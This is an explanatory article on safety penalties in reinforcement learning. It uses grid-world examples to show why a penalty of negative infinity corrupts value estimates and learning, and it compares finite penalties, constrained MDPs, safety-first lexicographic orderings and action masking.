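# Negative Infinity as a Safety Penalty in Reinforcement Learning, and How Finite Safety Rewards Are Chosen

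## What are rewards, values and safety penalties?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a program, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more total reward. Engineers use this method to train game-playing programs, robots and language models. If an outcome would do harm, the designer also needs a way to discourage it. The simplest way is a safety penalty, a negative reward that the agent receives when it enters a state it should never enter. P is the size of that penalty.

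Such penalties are part of the wider field of safe reinforcement learning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines the field as learning to maximise expected reward in problems where the system must also perform reasonably or respect safety constraints during training, after it, or both.

Choosing P is harder than it looks, and using an infinite P to mean "never" causes problems of its own. Both difficulties come from how an agent calculates the value of a state, which a nine-square grid can illustrate.

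### A robot, a goal and a pit

| T1 | T2 | T3 |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | M2 (wet) | M3 |
| Start | Pit | Goal |

A robot begins on Start and must reach Goal without falling into Pit. A *state* describes everything about the agent's situation that is relevant to what can happen next, which here is just the robot's square. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state, here a move up, down, left or right. A move into the outer wall leaves the robot where it is.

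*Transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state, given the present state and the action. On a dry square, every move works. M2, directly above the pit, is wet, so whatever move the robot tries there, it has a one in ten chance of sliding into the pit instead. An *episode* is one attempt, from Start until the robot enters Goal or Pit.

Entering Goal gives a reward of 10, called the *task reward* because it is the reward for doing the job. Entering Pit gives −P, where P is 10 for now. All other moves give 0.

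A *policy* is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. Two policies matter in this grid. The short route goes up to M1, across M2 to M3, and down to Goal, which takes four moves. The long route goes up to the top row, along it, and down through M3 to Goal, which takes six moves. The *failure probability* of a policy is the chance that an agent following it from a given start ever reaches an unsafe state. It is 0.1 for the short route and zero for the long one.

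The *discount factor*, written γ, gives the robot a reason to hurry. It is a number between 0 and 1 that makes rewards count for less the later they come. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts in full on the next move, as 9 one move later, and as 8.1 a move after that. In tasks that never end, discounting also keeps the total reward finite, provided the individual rewards are bounded.

### Value and the Bellman equation

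The *value* of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from that state onwards if it follows the policy. "Expect" here means an average over many episodes, so a policy with a high value can still have disastrous outcomes. García and Fernández reproduce an example by the researcher Matthias Heger in which one policy averages 311 points and another 310 (leaving out a small term common to both). An agent that maximises value picks the first policy, even though its worst outcome is 44 and the second policy never drops below 310.

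Nobody has to simulate thousands of episodes to find a value, because the value of each state depends in a simple way on the values of the states that can follow it. The Bellman equation expresses the relation:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) [ r + γ V(s′) ]

V(s) is the value of state s, π(a|s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in that state, and p(s′|s,a) is the transition probability, the chance that the action leads to state s′. Inside the brackets, r is the reward for that step and γV(s′) is the value of the next state, discounted by one step. The two sums average the bracketed quantity over every action the policy might pick and every state that might follow. A state that ends the episode has value zero because no reward can follow it.

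Applying the equation once to one state is called a *backup* because it carries information backwards from a state to its predecessor. The short route provides an example, starting with the state next to the goal.

At M3 the policy moves down. The floor is dry, so the robot enters Goal for certain and the episode ends:

V(M3) = 1 × [10 + 0.9 × 0] = 10

At M2 the policy moves right. Nine times in ten the robot reaches M3, which has just received its value of 10. One time in ten it slides into the pit:

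V(M2) = 0.9 × [0 + 0.9 × 10] + 0.1 × [−10 + 0.9 × 0] = 8.1 − 1 = 7.1

If the pit carried no penalty, M2 would be worth 8.1. The penalty on the pit therefore changes the value of the square before it, in proportion to the chance of entering the pit. It also lowers the value of M1, which does not touch the pit. One more backup gives M1 a value of 0.9 × 7.1 = 6.39, compared with 7.29 without the penalty.

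This version of the equation evaluates a given policy. To find the best policy, we replace the average over actions with a maximum. The value of a state is then the expected return from taking the best available action there and in every later state. A policy is *optimal* if it achieves that value in every state.

### Learning without a map

Both backups used the figure of one in ten for the wet square. A learning agent usually has no such figure. It has to try moves and adjust its estimates according to what happens, and two classic algorithms do this in almost the same way. Each keeps a table of Q(s,a), the estimated value of taking action a in state s. After each move the agent shifts the relevant entry a fraction α of the way towards a target:

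Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ target − Q(s,a) ]

The algorithms differ only in the target. *Q-learning* uses r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′), the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, whether or not the agent takes that action. *SARSA* uses r + γ Q(s′,a′), where a′ is the action the agent takes next. SARSA is named after the five items in its update: state, action, reward, state, action. Q-learning is usually called off-policy and SARSA on-policy, as in Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

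The distinction matters for safety because a learning agent must explore. It commonly takes the action that looks best most of the time and a random one otherwise, for example on one move in ten. Suppose the robot steps from M1 to M2, and its table lists values of 7.1 for moving right from M2 and −10 for moving down into the pit. If the robot then randomly moves down, Q-learning still updates the entry for M1 using the higher value, so its target is 0.9 × 7.1 = 6.39. SARSA uses the value of the move actually taken, so its target is 0.9 × (−10) = −9. Over many visits, SARSA therefore learns lower values than Q-learning for squares where a random move could be disastrous.

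A well-known test of the difference uses a larger grid with a cliff along one side. Each move gives a reward of −1, and a fall gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The floor isn't slippery, so the agent falls only because of its own exploration. Q-learning learns the shortest path, which runs right along the edge, and the agent keeps falling off during training. SARSA learns a longer path further from the cliff. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) describes the SARSA policy as more robust and the Q-learning policy as optimal but not robust. If the share of random moves shrinks gradually to zero, SARSA also ends up on the edge path, because the agent no longer risks a random step off the cliff.

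With either algorithm, the agent can't learn from a penalty of any size until it has received that penalty at least once. García and Fernández point out that ordinary exploration is blind to risk, because without outside knowledge the agent has to visit a bad state before it can label the state as bad. In their example, a helicopter learning to hover can crash repeatedly as a result.

When there are too many states to list in a table, agents use a *value network*, a neural network that takes in a description of a state and outputs an estimate of its value. Training reduces the squared error between the estimate and its target. A *policy-gradient method* instead adjusts the policy's parameters directly, making actions more likely when they led to more reward than expected and less likely when they led to less.

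### Unsafe and unviable states

An *unsafe state* is one that the designer wants the agent never to enter. Pit is the only one in the grid, and entering it ends the episode. The agent has to look more than one move ahead, because failure can become unavoidable before it happens. A car heading for a wall too fast to brake or swerve in time has not crashed yet, but the driver can no longer prevent the crash. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) formally includes such states in its theory of penalties. An *unviable state* is one that is not itself unsafe but from which every policy leads to an unsafe state. M2, the wet square, would be unviable if it were a chute that sent the robot into the pit on every attempt to leave.

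When every action has a certain result, either some policy avoids failure forever from a given safe state or no policy does. The division is less clear when results depend on chance. *Viability of Future Actions* counts a state as viable only if some policy avoids failure with probability 1. M2 does not meet this definition, since even the best move from it carries a one-in-ten risk. But a robot on M2 is far from certain to fail, and its next move matters a good deal. M2 is a state with unavoidable risk, and most states of a physical machine are probably more like M2 than like the dry squares or the chute.

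### A penalty in the reward, or a separate constraint

One of the two main ways to tell an agent about the pit is a safety penalty, which is added to the task reward. This is convenient because the problem remains an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, so any standard algorithm can work on it.

Wachi, Shen and Sui note in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that when reward and safety cost share a discount factor, the value of their weighted sum is the weighted sum of their values. For the short route, the value of M1 is 7.29 − 0.09P, where 7.29 is the value of the task alone and 0.09P is the expected penalty, a 0.1 chance of a fall, discounted by one step, times P. The multiplier on a safety term in such a sum is its *safety weight*, which here is P.

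Bista (2026) warns in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an agent facing a penalty of −100 for a collision may still choose to collide. The agent may expect more than 100 in reward elsewhere, the penalty may be on the wrong scale, or the value estimates may be poor in situations the agent has rarely met. In the first case, nothing has malfunctioned, because the agent is maximising exactly the reward the designer specified.

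The other way is to impose safety as a condition instead of including it in the reward. The standard framework is the *constrained Markov decision process*. A Markov decision process has the same parts as the grid, namely states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor, and the next state depends only on the present state and action. The constrained version adds a non-negative safety cost c(s,a), which the agent incurs alongside the reward, and a *constraint budget* d, the maximum expected total safety cost allowed for a policy. The problem is to find the policy with the highest expected task reward that stays within this budget. A system with several hazards can have several costs, each with its own budget. The problem statement keeps reward and cost separate, although many algorithms for solving it reintroduce a safety weight.

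In the grid, the cost is 1 for entering the pit and 0 otherwise. An episode can contain at most one fall, so the expected cost, without discounting, is the failure probability. With a budget of zero, the robot must take the long route. A budget of 0.1 permits the short one. With a budget of 0.05, the best permitted policy is to toss a coin at M1 and take the short route on heads. This meets the budget exactly, but the robot still walks across the wet square on half its trips. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that a limit on expected total cost does not make each individual action safe. Wachi and colleagues compare seven forms of constraint, including some stricter ones that cap the cost at every step with probability 1.

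A constraint's threshold is meaningful on its own, unlike a penalty such as P = 162. A designer can discuss a limit of "at most one fall in a thousand episodes" with a client or a regulator. Someone still has to choose the threshold, and García and Fernández list this choice first among the drawbacks of constrained methods, since a poor one makes the agent either too reckless or too timid.

The designer has less guidance when choosing a penalty. At M1, the long route has a value of 6.56 for any penalty P, because it never risks the pit. The short route has a value of 6.84 if P is 5, so the best policy crosses the wet square, and 6.39 if P is 10, so the best policy goes round. The two routes tie at P = 8.1, but that figure is specific to this grid. If the reward at Goal were 100 instead of 10, the tie would be at 81. With the original reward, if the robot slipped one time in a hundred instead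 of one in ten, the tie would be at 162. Outside toy examples, designers seldom know the chance of slipping. Teaching examples set the penalty at 1 for a pole that falls over, 3 for a robot that runs its battery flat and 100 for a fall from the cliff.

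## What does a penalty of negative infinity do to value estimates?

A designer who can't decide on a finite P may be tempted to set it to infinity. This seems to express the intention exactly, since the robot should never fall into the pit at any price. On the grid, the first two backups for the short route then come out as follows:

V(M2) = 0.9 × [0 + 0.9 × 10] + 0.1 × [−∞] = 8.1 − ∞ = −∞

V(M1) = 0 + 0.9 × (−∞) = −∞

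When P was 10, the one-in-ten chance of slipping reduced the penalty to 1 at M2, and discounting reduced it to 0.9 at M1. Both reductions are multiplications, and infinity multiplied by any positive number is still infinity. M1 would have the same value, negative infinity, even if the chance of slipping were one in a billion and the wet square were a hundred moves away.

### Which states become worth negative infinity

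To see how far the infinity spreads, take one policy and one starting state. Let f₁ be the probability that the agent enters an unsafe state on its first move, f₂ the probability that it does so on its second, and so on. Failure ends the episode, so it can happen only once, and the failure probability is the sum f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + … The value of the state is

V = (value of the task reward alone) − P × (f₁ + γf₂ + γ²f₃ + …)

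On the short route from M1 only f₂ differs from zero. It equals 0.1, which gives the 7.29 − 0.09P found earlier.

Now let P be infinite. If γ and the failure probability are both positive, at least one of the f's is positive, so the sum in brackets is positive and the penalty term is infinite. The task reward cannot offset it, because if no single reward is larger than R, the discounted total is at most R/(1 − γ). The value is therefore −∞. If the failure probability is zero, the agent never receives the penalty, and the value depends only on the task reward.

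The optimal value of a state is the value of the best policy from that state, so it is −∞ exactly when every policy from that state has a positive probability of failure.

As Bertsekas (2012) explains in *Measure Theoretic Issues in Dynamic Programming*, the classical expectation of a quantity that can be infinite is the expectation of its positive part minus that of its negative part, and it exists as long as one of the two is finite. Bounded task rewards guarantee this. If the designer also gave the goal a reward of plus infinity, the expected value of a risky route would be ∞ − ∞, which has no natural value. The standard monograph by Bertsekas and Shreve (1978) works with costs, which an agent minimises, and adopts the rule that ∞ − ∞ = ∞. In terms of reward, this rule gives any such route a value of −∞, the worst possible.

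In a problem with finitely many states, we can find the states whose optimal value is −∞ by elimination. We first cross out the unsafe states. We then cross out every state in which each available action has some chance of leading to a crossed-out state, and repeat this step until it crosses out nothing new. Each remaining state has at least one action that is certain to lead to a remaining state or end the episode safely.

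On the grid, the first pass crosses out M2, because the robot may slip whatever it tries there. The second pass crosses out nothing, because M1 has a dry square above it, T2 has one on either side, and M3 has the goal below it. So M2 is the only square besides the pit with a value of −∞. At M1 the robot compares −∞ for the short route with 6.56 for the long one and takes the long one, as the designer wanted.

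An infinite penalty does not harm the optimal choice in states where a risk-free policy exists. Massiani and colleagues call the set of such states in a deterministic system the *viability kernel*. They show that a large enough finite penalty is also sufficient in those states.

At the other extreme, suppose every move from every square on the grid has a one-in-a-million chance of landing the robot in the pit. The first pass now gives every square a value of −∞ except the goal, where the episode is already over. The same happens in any problem where no action is perfectly safe. This is often true of simulated robots, because engineers tend to model disturbances with a bell curve, which gives some probability to a push of any size. If a big enough push can knock the robot over from any position, every position is worth −∞.

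For most physical machines, then, the calculation probably cannot distinguish a small risk from a large one. *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2024) studies a function that deliberately makes the same yes-or-no division. Its value is 1 if a policy has any positive probability of ever entering the failure region, and 0 otherwise. The paper applies it to systems in which each action has only one possible result, so a yes or no fully describes each state. When results depend on chance, the same division puts M2 in the same class as a chute that leads straight into the pit.

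### Two routes and the option of staying home

A second example, without discounting, shows what this does to a decision. A robot can reach its destination by two routes. The short route earns a task reward of 10 per trip on average and has a failure probability of 0.01. The long route earns 8 on average and has a failure probability of 0.0001. With a penalty of size P, the values are

short: 10 − 0.01P  long: 8 − 0.0001P

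The long route is a hundred times safer but earns two fewer points of task reward. Either could be a reasonable choice, depending on how bad a failure would be. If P is infinite, both routes have a value of −∞, so they tie with each other and with a third route that fails on 99 trips out of 100.

If every policy is worth −∞, every policy counts as optimal, including one that drives straight into the pit. In practice, the agent's choice then depends on a detail of the software, such as which action comes first in the list.

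*A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) uses the example of planning an ascent of Mount Everest. Every route to the summit carries some risk of death, and a climber may well regard the cost of dying as infinite. Every plan then has an infinite expected cost, so comparing expected costs doesn't help the climber choose one. Yet climbers prefer some routes to others, and the obvious reason is that some carry a lower risk of death.

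If the robot has a third option of staying home, with a reward of 0 and no risk, it never leaves, because 0 is higher than −∞. No task reward can change this. Staying home would still be better if the long route had a reward of a million and failed once in a billion trips. The same happens in the grid if the robot falls into the pit once in a million visits to M3, the only dry square next to the goal. The robot can no longer reach the goal without risk, so the optimal policy is to move around the remaining squares forever and collect nothing.

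An infinite penalty therefore makes the agent indifferent between its options if they all carry some risk, and makes it do nothing useful if that is the only risk-free option. A tiny change in risk can switch it from one to the other. If staying home has a one-in-a-billion chance of failure because the ceiling might collapse, all three options again have a value of negative infinity, and the robot has no reason to avoid the short route.

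So the robot's behaviour depends on whether a probability is exactly zero, which observation can't establish. After 10,000 trips without an accident, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the risk per trip is below about 3 in 10,000. Software that estimates transition probabilities from data has the same problem. If it assigns zero probability to events absent from the data, an action tried once without incident appears perfectly safe. If it gives every such event a small positive probability, a common precaution, every action appears to carry some risk and all values become −∞.

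### Why value iteration may never settle

When the transition probabilities are known, the standard way to compute the true values is *value iteration*. It starts from arbitrary estimates, applies the backup to every state in turn, and repeats these sweeps until the estimates stop changing.

With bounded rewards and a discount factor γ below 1, the method always converges, because each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ. If γ is 0.9 and the initial estimates are off by up to 50, after a hundred sweeps they are off by at most about 0.0013. This argument fails if even one state has a true value of −∞, because any finite estimate of that value has an infinite error, which remains infinite when multiplied by 0.9.

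The outcome depends on where the infinity comes from. If the reward for entering the pit is −∞ and all the initial estimates are finite, the sweeps reproduce the crossing-out procedure in exact arithmetic. The infinities spread one step per sweep and stop spreading after at most as many sweeps as there are states. The estimates of the surviving states then converge as usual.

However, the initial estimates matter, unlike in an ordinary discounted problem. Take a single state with one action that returns the agent to the same state and gives a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, the Bellman equation is V = 1 + 0.9V. The sensible solution is 10, but −∞ also satisfies the equation, and an algorithm that starts there can never leave, even though the problem contains no hazard. Castellano and colleagues found that their yes-or-no equation has the same flaw, since one of its solutions classifies every action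 in every state as unsafe. They gave their learning algorithm a set of states known in advance to be safe, and observed that this helped stop it from converging to the false solution.

Finite costs can also add up to an infinite value. Kolobov and colleagues study problems without discounting, in which an agent incurs a cost for each action until it reaches a goal. A *dead end* is a state from which the agent can never reach a goal. If every action in a dead end has a cost of 1, the total cost J from that state must satisfy J = 1 + J, which has no finite solution. Value iteration starting from zero produces the estimates 1, 2, 3 and so on, which keep growing but never reach infinity.

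This is a problem even when the agent could easily have avoided the dead end, because value iteration sweeps over all states, including those a sensible agent would never enter. Considering only the states reachable from the start doesn't help, since a bad move may still lead from there into a dead end. The algorithm would have to recognise which estimates are growing without limit, but an estimate of 1,000 could be one of these or could be converging to 1,001. Kolobov and colleagues knew of no solution to this problem.

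Search algorithms that work outwards from the starting state work better when the dead ends are avoidable. The estimated costs of the dead ends rise until every route through them looks worse than some other route, and the search stops considering them. But two well-known algorithms of this kind, LAO* and LRTDP, may keep updating a dead end forever unless the programmer modifies them. If every route risks a dead end, there is no better route to switch to.

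### One accident in a table of estimates

A learning agent begins with finite estimates and revises them as accidents happen. The Q-learning update from the previous section can also be written as a weighted average:

Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α × target

Suppose α is 0.1 and the agent has an accident with a large but finite penalty. The estimate drops sharply, and each later update removes a tenth of the remaining drop, so less than 1% of it is left after 44 updates. The estimate therefore reflects how often accidents happen, because it recovers more between rare accidents than between frequent ones.

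With an infinite penalty, the first accident sets the estimate to −∞. Later successful trips can't change it, because nine-tenths of −∞ plus a tenth of any finite target is still −∞. Even after a million of them, the estimate would show only that an accident had happened.

After 100 trips on each route, the probability that an accident has happened is 63% on the short route and 1% on the long one. The table will often rank the two correctly at this stage, but only because no accident has happened on the long route yet. After 10,000 trips on each, an accident has almost certainly happened on the short route, and the probability for the long route has risen to 63%. More experience makes the estimates less useful because both entries eventually become −∞.

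The agent can also rank the routes wrongly by chance. If the robot alternates between them, there is about a one in a hundred chance that the first accident happens on the long, safer route. The agent then has an estimate of −∞ for that route and a finite estimate for the riskier one, so it will prefer the riskier route until an accident happens there too.

In a problem with several steps, Q-learning limits the spread of −∞ to some extent, because its target uses the best action in the next state. One slip while moving right from M2 sets only that entry to −∞. M2's other three entries stay finite, so the entry for stepping from M1 to M2 does too. The maximum becomes −∞ only after all four moves from M2 have ended in a slip, and −∞ can then spread to the neighbouring squares. Until then, M2 appears to have a good move, although the untested moves are at least as risky as the one that failed.

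If the agent explores for long enough, Q-learning reaches the correct values for the grid. The robot can still move on seven squares, with four actions on each, so there are 28 entries. Eight of them end at −∞: the four moves from M2, the three moves that enter M2 from dry squares, and the move from Start directly into the pit. The other 20 remain finite, and the agent takes the long route.

SARSA does much worse because its target also reflects random moves. Suppose the robot moves from Start up to M1, where the careful choice is to continue up to T1. If the robot explores by moving right instead, and the entry for that move is already −∞, the entry for moving from Start to M1 also becomes −∞. A single exploratory move is enough to cause this, even though M1 has a safe exit.

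SARSA estimates the value of the policy that the agent follows, including its random moves. As long as the agent makes random moves, it has some chance of falling into the pit from any of the seven squares, so by the earlier derivation every square is worth −∞ under that policy. Of the table's 28 entries, only the one for moving down from M3 to the goal stays finite, because that move always ends the episode before the agent can make another random move. At Start, all four actions eventually tie at −∞, so the agent can't use the table to choose a move towards the goal.

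Phasing out the random moves brings SARSA to the best policy when penalties are finite, but it doesn't help when the penalty is −∞. Later updates can't raise an entry that reached −∞ during exploration, so the agent keeps those entries after it stops exploring.

### "Not a number"

These calculations assumed exact arithmetic. Computers follow a standard for floating-point numbers, IEEE 754, which includes plus and minus infinity. *Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Goldberg, 1991) gives the rule for calculating with them, which is to replace infinity with a finite number and see what the result approaches as that number grows. Thus 4 − ∞ is −∞, since subtracting ever larger numbers from 4 gives ever lower results. But ∞ − ∞, 0 × ∞ and ∞/∞ could come to anything, depending on how fast each part grows or shrinks, so the computer returns NaN ("not a number").

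The standard form of the Q-learning update, Q + α(target − Q), is algebraically equal to the weighted average above, but it fails when Q is −∞. If the target is 10, for example, the difference in parentheses is +∞, and adding it to −∞ gives NaN. So after the first accident sets an action's entry to −∞, the next attempt at that action, successful or not, changes the entry to NaN.

A NaN is worse than an infinity because almost any calculation that involves a NaN produces another NaN. According to *Infinity and NaN*, a page in the GNU C Library manual, a NaN is not equal to, greater than or less than anything, including itself. Many programs find the best action by going through a list and replacing the current best whenever they find a higher value. If the first action's value is NaN, no later value counts as higher, so the program selects the first action. The agent may therefore always take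 an action that once led to disaster.

The stopping rule of value iteration can fail for the same reason. A program usually repeats sweeps until the largest change in any estimate is below some small number. If a state is worth −∞ both before and after a sweep, its change is −∞ − (−∞), which is NaN. Goldberg points out that a loop that repeats until a variable passes a limit will run forever if that variable becomes NaN.

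A penalty of −∞ can also corrupt the value of a perfectly safe state, because programs often calculate a backup by multiplying a full table of probabilities by a full list of values. For a dry square far from the pit, one of these products is 0 × −∞. In probability theory this product counts as 0, because an impossible outcome adds nothing to an average, but the computer returns NaN ("not a number"), which makes the whole sum NaN. The value of the long route then becomes NaN too, although the route carries no risk.

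An infinite penalty affects more states when a network estimates the values, because all states share the same weights. Suppose a simple network estimates a state's value as V = wx + b, where x is a measurement such as the robot's distance from a landmark, and w and b are the weights. If w starts at 3 and b at 0, a state with x = 2 has an estimated value of 6. If the robot then has an accident in that state, the training target becomes −∞. Training changes each weight in proportion to the error, which is infinite, so a single update sets both w and b to −∞.

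Every other estimate depends on those two weights. A state with x = 5 is now worth −∞, although the robot may never have had an accident there. The estimates at x = 0 and x = −1 are NaN, because they require −∞ × 0 and ∞ − ∞. One more training step, on an ordinary move at x = 5, adds +∞ to weights that are already −∞. Both weights become NaN, and so does the estimate for every state. Larger networks fail the same way, often sooner. Adam, a common training method, divides each adjustment by a running measure of its size, which gives ∞/∞, so the weights can become NaN on the first step.

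The engineer may get no warning when this happens. *Dealing with NaNs and infs*, a documentation page for the popular reinforcement learning library Stable-Baselines3, warns that a single infinity or NaN can leave a model "completely corrupted". The program does not crash, and the bad value spreads from one calculation to the next until all the numbers in the model are infinite or NaN. The library offers a tool that checks the observations, rewards and actions and reports where the first bad value came from, which in this case would be the penalty.

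If the agent learns from a store of past experience, going back to a saved copy of the network helps only temporarily, because the accident is still in the store and training will eventually draw it again. *Clipping* the rewards works better. This means replacing any reward outside a chosen range with the nearest value inside it. If the lowest allowed reward is −1,000, the program receives −1,000 when the robot falls into the pit and the arithmetic works again, but the penalty P is then 1,000 instead of infinity.

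## How can safety come first without an infinite penalty?

A designer who gives the pit a reward of −∞ usually means that no gain in task reward should justify extra risk. We can follow this rule without giving the pit any value. We compare policies by failure probability, and look at task reward only if the failure probabilities are equal. This *safety-first ordering* is also called a lexicographic ordering, because dictionaries sort words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match.

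This ordering compares failure probability and task reward separately, without adding them together. For the two routes in the previous section, the pairs are (0.01, 10) for the short route and (0.0001, 8) for the long one. The robot takes the long route because 0.0001 is less than 0.01. If a third route also failed once in ten thousand trips but earned 9, the robot would take that one.

### Why no single number expresses the rule

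In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences obey a few axioms chooses as if maximising the average of a number called utility. One of these axioms is *continuity*. It requires that if someone prefers A to B and B to C, they also prefer a gamble between A and C to getting B for certain, provided the chance of C is small enough.

Let A be a delivery worth 10, B a delivery worth 8, and C a fall into the pit, with a penalty of P. An agent that maximises expected reward prefers a gamble between A and C to a certain B whenever the chance of a fall is below 2/(10 + P). It accepts any risk below 1 in 500 if P is 990, and any risk below one in a million if P is 1,999,990. A larger penalty lowers this limit but never brings it to zero, which is where the designer's rule sets it. The safety-first ordering therefore violates continuity, and no finite penalty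 can reproduce it for every possible gamble.

Infinite values cause the same problem in Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that if God may exist and salvation is infinitely good, then trying to believe has infinite expected value and is the only rational choice. In *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, Hájek (2003) objects that the conclusion doesn't follow even if we grant every premise. Someone could toss a coin and try to believe only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is still infinity, so this plan has the same expected value as Pascal's. So does going for a beer, because the drinker still has some chance of ending up a believer. The careful and reckless routes we compared earlier tie in the same way, except that both have an expected value of negative infinity.

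Three of the repairs Hájek considers are also open to our designer. The first replaces ∞ with an infinite number that is larger than half of itself, such as one of John Conway's infinite surreal numbers. The second uses a lexicographic ordering, which splits value into a "heavenly" and an "earthly" part and lets any difference in the heavenly part outweigh every difference in the earthly part. The third uses a finite reward large enough to persuade the most sceptical person who gives God's existence any real chance. Such a reward exists because only finitely many people will ever live, so one of these chances is the smallest.

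Hájek thinks none of these repairs work for Pascal, because Pascal's theology requires salvation to be the best thing possible and each repair leaves room for something better. A robot's designer only needs the robot to rank its routes correctly, so a fall into the pit doesn't have to be the worst event possible.

### Avoidable and unavoidable dead ends

Kolobov and colleagues turned the ordering into an algorithm for planning problems in which each action has a cost and the agent tries to reach a goal. Dead ends are *avoidable* if some policy is certain to reach the goal from the start. In that case, at least one policy has a finite expected cost, so minimising expected cost still works. Dead ends are *unavoidable* if every policy has some chance of ending in one, and the designer then has to decide whether to give them a finite cost.

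In one example, someone remembers on the day of a concert that it is in another city. A private jet will almost certainly get them there in time, while an ordinary flight with a connection is much cheaper but may arrive too late. Missing the concert costs only the price of the concert ticket, so the ordinary flight is the sensible choice.

Even a finite penalty can make a state that might lead to the goal look worse than a dead end. Let D be the penalty for a dead end, and suppose a state has only one action, which carries a penalty of ε(D + 1). The action leads to the goal with a small probability ε and to a dead end otherwise. The expected total penalty is ε(D + 1) + (1 − ε)D = D + ε, which is more than D however large D is. Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the agent give up and take the penalty D in any state where the expected penalty for continuing is at least D. This adds one action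 to an ordinary planning problem, so ordinary algorithms can solve it.

For problems like climbing Everest, where climbers may refuse to put a price on death, Kolobov and colleagues use a two-stage algorithm that ranks plans first by their probability of reaching the goal. Among plans that tie, it chooses the one with the lowest expected cost, counting only the trips that reach the goal.

The first stage ignores costs and finds the highest possible probability of success from each state, written P*. At a goal, P* is 1. Elsewhere, it is the average P* of the next state under the best action. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) describes the same calculation as an ordinary cost problem in which reaching the goal has a cost of −1 and everything else has a cost of 0. Loops make the calculation harder. If a robot can walk back and forth between two squares, an estimate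 of 1 for both satisfies the equation even if neither square leads to the goal, so the algorithm has to find and remove such loops.

The second stage keeps only the actions that achieve P* and finds the lowest-cost policy that uses them. It also discards the dead ends and adjusts the transition probabilities to describe only successful trips. Suppose an action leads 80% of the time to a state where success is certain, and otherwise to a state where the chance of success is one half. The overall chance of success is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Of the successful trips, 0.8/0.9, or 89%, go through the first state and 11% through the second, so the algorithm replaces the original 80% and 20% with these figures. All remaining costs are finite, so ordinary value iteration can find the policy.

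### When a finite penalty is enough

Kolobov and colleagues also prove that the two-stage method is often unnecessary. Every problem of this kind has a finite *penalty threshold*, and any penalty above it leads to the same optimal policies as the safety-first rule.

This doesn't contradict the argument from continuity. No finite penalty can reproduce the safety-first ordering over all possible gambles, because two gambles can differ in risk by an arbitrarily small amount. But a problem with finitely many states and actions has only finitely many policies that pick a definite action in each state, so there is a smallest gap in risk between the safest of these policies and the rest. A large enough finite penalty makes even that gap outweigh any possible saving in cost. Hájek's finite reward for the most sceptical person works for the same reason.

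A three-state example from the paper shows what happens at the threshold. From the start, one action costs 3 and always reaches the goal. Another costs 1 and reaches the goal or a dead end with equal probability. With a dead-end penalty of D = 4, the gamble has an expected cost of 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, the same as the certain route. A planner that minimises expected cost may therefore return either policy, even though the gamble fails half the time. The certain route is the only optimal choice when the penalty is above 4, and the gamble is the only one when it is below 4.

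The theorem is right about safety but too strong on the tie-break, because a finite penalty counts the cost of failed trips and the two-stage method doesn't. Suppose one route costs 3 and succeeds half the time. On a second route, a coin toss sends the agent along either a path that costs 0 and succeeds 90% of the time or a path that costs 10 and succeeds 10% of the time. The second route also succeeds half the time overall, but its average cost is 5 over all trips and 1 over the successful ones. The two-stage method therefore picks the second route, while a finite penalty of any size picks the first.

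Kolobov and colleagues compared the methods on 21 problems from planning competitions. After looking at each problem, they guessed that D = 500 would be enough, and they were right every time. Planning with this penalty was at least ten times faster than the two-stage method. The speedup was largest on problems where the goal was always reachable. The two-stage method's initial guess of P* = 1 was already correct there, but the algorithm had to examine every reachable state and action to prove it.

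They also tested whether planning was fast only because D was as small as 500. If a dead end's estimated cost starts at 0 and rises by 1 with each update, it takes D updates to reach its final value. But raising D to 500 million made planning take at most one and a half times as long, because the software recognised most dead ends immediately and set their cost to D. Without this shortcut, planning times rose by orders of magnitude.

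These programs were given all the transition probabilities and didn't have to learn anything, so the result doesn't show that a learning agent would work with a penalty of 500 million. Kolobov and colleagues found a good penalty easy to guess, but they knew of no principled way to choose one. They could confirm that 500 was large enough because they had also solved the problems the slow way.

### Forbidding actions instead of pricing them

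A designer who knows which actions are unacceptable can remove them from the agent's choices. The standard technique, *action masking*, often gives these actions a score of −∞, or a huge negative number that works like it, without causing any of the problems described earlier.

A policy network usually gives each action a score and converts the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example in which four actions each have a score of 1, so each has a probability of 25%. To forbid the third action, the program replaces its score with −100,000,000. Because e to that power is practically zero, the probabilities become 33%, 33%, 0% and 33%. The agent never takes the forbidden action, and no training signal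 reaches its score.

The extreme score is harmless because it never enters an average of rewards. It affects one choice in one state and doesn't spread to earlier states. The mask causes trouble only if it covers every action. Softmax then returns NaN if the scores are −∞, or picks a forbidden action at random if they are equal large negative numbers.

Huang and Ontañón compared masking with penalties in a simple strategy game where the agent had to harvest resources. Most of its possible commands were invalid, for instance because they addressed an empty square. On the smallest map, a random choice of unit was valid one time in eight, and on the largest about one time in 300. Agents trained with a mask averaged 40 points on all four map sizes. Some agents trained with a penalty for invalid commands did as well on the smallest map, but none averaged more than 1 point on the larger ones.

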